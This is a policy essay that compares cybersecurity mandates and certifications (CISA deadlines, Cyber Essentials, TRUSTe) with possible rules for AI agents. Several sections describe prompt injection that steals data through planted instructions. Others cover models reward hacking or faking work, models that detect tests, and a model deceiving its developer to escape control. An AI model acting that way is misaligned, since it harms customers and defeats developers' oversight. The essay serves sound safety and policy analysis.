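In June 2026 CISA issued a new directive that lets agencies postpone work on less dangerous flaws and concentrate on the worst (CISA, 2026). Agencies now rank a flaw by whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Satter (2026) reports that agencies have three days to deal with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers now use AI. They can comply by fixing the product, disabling it or taking it off the internet. The last two are containment, so an agency can meet the deadline even if it can't repair the flaw in time.

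FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, also requires some private companies to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

### Cyber Essentials and its insurance record

Cyber Essentials is a British government certificate for organisations that adopt five basic kinds of protection against common internet attacks. At the basic level, an organisation answers questions about its own security and an assessor checks the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an independent tester also examines a sample of its systems. Both certificates last a year.

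Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified holders of the same policy. In October 2024 a minister gave a newer figure of 92%, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

These figures could overstate the effect of certification, because careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose careful firms make one claim a year per 100 policies and careless firms make five, whether or not they have a certificate. If only the careful firms get certified, certified firms will make 80% fewer claims even though the certificate changes nothing. Pye Tait Consulting found that certified organisations thought it highly likely they would have adopted the protections anyway. This gives the explanation some support, though the organisations may have been overconfident.

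The protections seem to work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which they mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities tested, while none were mitigated without them. It is unclear how many organisations adopt the protections because of the certificate. Insurers could find out by comparing each firm's claims before and after certification, and check whether the independent test at the higher level makes a further difference.

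The Record reports just over 31,000 certificates among more than 5 million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, even though smaller firms get £25,000 of cyber insurance at no extra cost if their whole organisation is certified. Certificates for hurricane-resistant homes also remained rare in most American states without large discounts or grants.

### How a seal can attract the wrong applicants

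A badly run privacy seal can be worse than none. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) used automated tests for spam, spyware and other abuses on about half a million popular sites, and found that 5.4% of sites with a seal from the company TRUSTe were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, TRUSTe had certified about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

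Economists call this *adverse selection*, meaning that an offer attracts the people it suits least. A simplified example shows how it can happen:

1. A seal costs $5,000 a year, and visitors can't tell honest sites from dishonest ones.
2. An honest shop that customers already trust would gain $4,000 from the seal. A spammer would gain $8,000, because wary visitors would now hand over their email addresses.
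3. If the certifier believes whatever applicants write about themselves, the spammer makes $3,000 by applying and the shop loses $1,000. Only the spammer applies.
4. Now suppose the certifier inspects applicants, catches 80% of spammers and keeps their fees. A spammer now expects to lose $3,400 and stays away.
5. Once visitors learn that the seal is reliable, it may be worth $6,000 to the honest shop, which then applies.

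The example also shows why good inspection is hard to sustain. If better inspection raises the fee above $6,000, the honest shop drops out again. BBBOnLine, a competing seal with stricter checks, had only three untrustworthy sites among the 287 in Edelman's data. But it had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed to new applicants. Three bad sites are too few to show clearly that its members were better than average.

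TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict, because the sites it certified paid its fees. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. Edelman suggests that the seal survived because visitors learned slowly and still associated it with its respectable early members. The share of untrustworthy sites among its members rose from zero in January 1998 to 3.4% in January 2006, assuming that the sites found untrustworthy at the end of that period had been so all along.

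TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every applicant that passed had to change something first. This may be true without contradicting Edelman. If 17 of every 100 applicants are untrustworthy and TRUSTe rejects 12 of those 17, then 5 of the 88 it certifies (5.7%) are still untrustworthy.

A better objection is that Edelman measured something TRUSTe did not certify. TRUSTe's rules allowed a site to send its users hundreds of emails a week if it met the disclosure requirements. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign that a site was safe in general, and a certificate can mislead people in this way even if every holder meets its standard. A separate concern is that Edelman sat on the advisory board of the company that supplied the test data.

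### Defaults in AI agents

Some AI products already have restrictive defaults. Microsoft's Windows agents, for example, are off until an administrator enables them. Other protections, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, are optional. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox for only nine of 30 prominent agents.

Some developers send users to a directory of vetted tools but let them add others, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Some also let users grant access to sensitive information once instead of permanently. Both resemble automatic enrolment, because the safer choice applies unless the user changes it.

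Users switch off some protections, as the reports of harm in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* show. These reports can't be used to estimate how many users do so, because they omit everyone who had no trouble. The Frontier Model Forum says that users who click through every approval request may create only an illusion of oversight, so counting the users who leave approvals on would overstate how many are protected.

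Google's default was easier for users to accept because two-step verification takes a few seconds and leaves the account as useful as before. An agent that asks for approval hundreds of times, however, defeats much of its purpose. A default that removes a rarely needed permission will probably last longer than one that interrupts the user all day.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a way to choose that permission. An agent is most dangerous when it can read private data, read text from strangers and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the usual route for stealing data. An email agent could ship with permission to write only to approved recipients. This would barely limit an agent that drafts replies to colleagues, but a sales agent that contacts new customers would need an exception.

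Practitioners seem increasingly worried about such permissions. Infosecurity Magazine reports that "excessive agency", meaning too many functions, permissions or opportunities to act alone, rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking. A vendor could test its defaults by randomly assigning different ones to new customers, then recording how many customers change them and how much data attackers can steal using planted instructions.

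### What AI laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce any "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, names four risks they must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control, but a prompt injection that steals one company's emails would probably not count as systemic.

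Another part of the Act comes closer to addressing prompt injection. It requires AI systems in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, to resist outsiders who exploit the systems' weaknesses to change their behavior. Most of these duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in many cases until December 2027. An ordinary coding or browser agent would often fall outside these areas anyway.

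California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control if the deception materially raises such a risk, but not one that cheats on a customer's programming task.

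SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. A company that significantly changes its safety plan must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This gives researchers better evidence of whether safety standards are changing over time, but it doesn't stop a company from lowering them. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold.

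The US federal government has instead set up a voluntary framework that gives it access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The executive order behind the framework disclaims any licensing requirement, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Early access could help officials find a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't give companies advance notice of which known failures they must mitigate and how well.

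None of these rules works like CISA's deadlines, which name a flaw and give a date by which somebody must deal with it.

### Certificates, auditors and insurers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. To certify an organisation, an auditor checks, for example, that it has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and planned how to handle them. This could help companies in which nobody is responsible for AI risks. But a company could meet the standard and still sell an agent that obeys many planted instructions, because the certificate covers the company's processes rather than the agent itself. Customers who take the certificate as proof that the agent is secure would be making the same mistake as people who trusted a website because it displayed TRUSTe's privacy seal.

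AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a newer standard for agents that includes technical tests. The company also arranges insurance, which could give it better incentives than TRUSTe's. A certifier loses money by certifying a bad agent if it pays for the agent's failures itself, but not if it collects fees and leaves the losses to another insurer.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading developers, based on secure access to information that the companies don't publish. It defines several levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The contributors include people at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, organisations that test AI models or certify products. They know the work well, but some of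 their employers could gain from more demand for it.

Insurers can charge less to customers with safeguards, or refuse to sell a policy without them. Pye Tait Consulting reports that a Cyber Essentials certificate made it easier for Kirbys, a British law firm, to get separate cyber insurance. Kirbys' broker said the certificate shows insurers that a firm takes the risk seriously. Some insurers may prefer to avoid AI risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An exclusion leaves the loss with the customer, which gives a deployer a reason to be careful but no guidance on which safeguards work.

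### Prompt injection and the building-code conditions

Building codes and inspected roofs had an effective measure, a way to check that builders had used it, an inspector independent of the builder, and records of losses that showed whether it worked. AI failures meet only some of these conditions:

| Condition | Prompt injection | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effective measure | Yes for containment, partly for prevention | Yes, though no complete fix |
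| Checkable compliance | Good for limits outside the model, poor for the model's resistance | Good for some training practices, poor for overall honesty |
| Independent inspector | Available but seldom documented | Few, and they need access to private records |
| Loss data | Poor | Almost none |

Among defences against prompt injection, containment is the most like a fire-resistant roof. Rescorla describes the current best practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage. A payment system that refuses any order above $10,000 will do so whatever the model has read. An inspector can check this by submitting an order for $10,001. The limit can also keep working after a change of model, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

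Checking whether a model resists malicious text is much harder. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems lack standard tests, and an attacker may find wording that no test included. The developer may also release a successor two months after a model passes. Cyber Essentials certificates last a year, which suits an organisation's password rules better than an agent that changes every few weeks.

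Penetration testers could serve as independent inspectors, but Staufer and colleagues found little documentation of outside testing. A rule requiring such tests would have to specify who chooses the tester, or companies could pick the most lenient tester.

The lack of loss data is the weakest point. Insurers knew which Alabama homes had a certificate and which had a claim after Hurricane Sally. With AI agents, an investigator may not record that a prompt injection caused a leak. Deadlines also need better records. The attacks Aonan Guan reported received no CVE numbers, according to The Next Web, so they could not enter CISA's catalogue even if criminals were using them. Giving such flaws numbers would take vendors little effort and would be useful even if no government imposed deadlines.

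### Reward hacking and the same conditions

The low cheating rates of the best models in Gray Swan's tests suggest that developers also have effective measures against reward hacking. But a regulator can't just require every developer to copy the best ones, because it may not know which training methods produced those low rates.

It could set a maximum cheating rate instead, but a developer under pressure to pass would have a reason to train its models on similar tests. The score would improve even if the models became no more honest with customers. A required test for reward hacking would then encourage companies to game the test, which is the same behavior they are trying to prevent in their models. Keeping the scenarios private and changing them often would help, but models may still detect that they are being tested.

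Some training practices are easier to check. An inspector could ask how many tasks are impossible, whether staff followed up on the cheats a classifier flagged, and whether agents can reach the internet. These questions cover problems that Anthropic and OpenAI found in their own training and testing. The inspector would need private records to answer them, so audits like those Brundage and colleagues propose suit reward hacking better than a certificate based on published documents.

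Data on losses from faked work is scarcer than data on losses from prompt injection, because a customer who accepts faked work may never find out. When customers do notice, they can complain or switch products, so developers have a commercial reason to address ordinary cheating in coding tools without a mandate. The case for a mandate is stronger for containment during training and testing, where failures can harm outsiders who have no contract with the developer and, like Hugging Face, could not have protected themselves by choosing a different model.

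### Would mandates freeze weak measures?

Unlike a fire-resistant roof, an AI safeguard can become obsolete while a rule still requires it. In November 2025, a regulator could reasonably have required the best safeguards then available for browser agents. On Anthropic's current test, those safeguards barely reduce successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Companies would have had to keep paying for them, and might have spent less on the newer models and screening that work much better.

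A company can also satisfy a rule by writing a plan, completing a form and obtaining a certificate without making its agent safer. If customers then trust the agent with more data, they could be worse off than before. Small deployers would find the forms especially expensive. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a rule for deployers alone can lead developers to do less about safety.

But these objections apply mainly to rules that name a particular technique or accept a document as proof. CISA's order lets an agency disconnect a system it can't repair. A rule for AI agents could similarly require a result, for example that an agent that reads text from strangers can't send private data to unapproved recipients. A company could comply by using CaMeL, limiting the agent to a list of approved addresses, or preventing it from sending messages at all. An inspector could plant instructions in test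 documents and check whether the agent sends out any private data. If a developer finds a complete fix for prompt injection, the regulator can relax the rule.

Mandates can also change. CISA replaced its approach after less than five years, and *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) describes the new directive as a move away from treating all flaws equally. Five years is a long time in AI, so a rule for AI agents would need to be reviewed much sooner.

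In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 76% of organisations that had held a Cyber Essentials certificate said it reduced the work of proving their security to customers. But one large firm said being certified never allowed it to skip questions on customers' questionnaires, and a medium-sized firm said certification only widened the scope of its security checks.

The reply works less well when the rule restricts the ability that makes an agent useful. A sales agent that writes to 50 new people a day would need 50 approvals a day, and its user would soon stop reading the requests. A regulator could exempt agents without access to sensitive data, or require approval only when a message contains it. Either option needs software that recognises sensitive data, and the rule would be only as reliable as that software.

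Deciding who has to comply is also difficult. CISA's deadlines bind the agencies that use flawed software, not the companies that make it. Goldstein and colleagues think customers should not have to carry this burden, and want manufacturers to remove whole types of flaw before release. The deployer of an AI agent can restrict its permissions but can't retrain the model or repair the developer's training tasks. A containment rule for deployers would therefore limit the damage from prompt injection, but would do nothing about an agent that learned to cheat, or escaped, before any customer used it.
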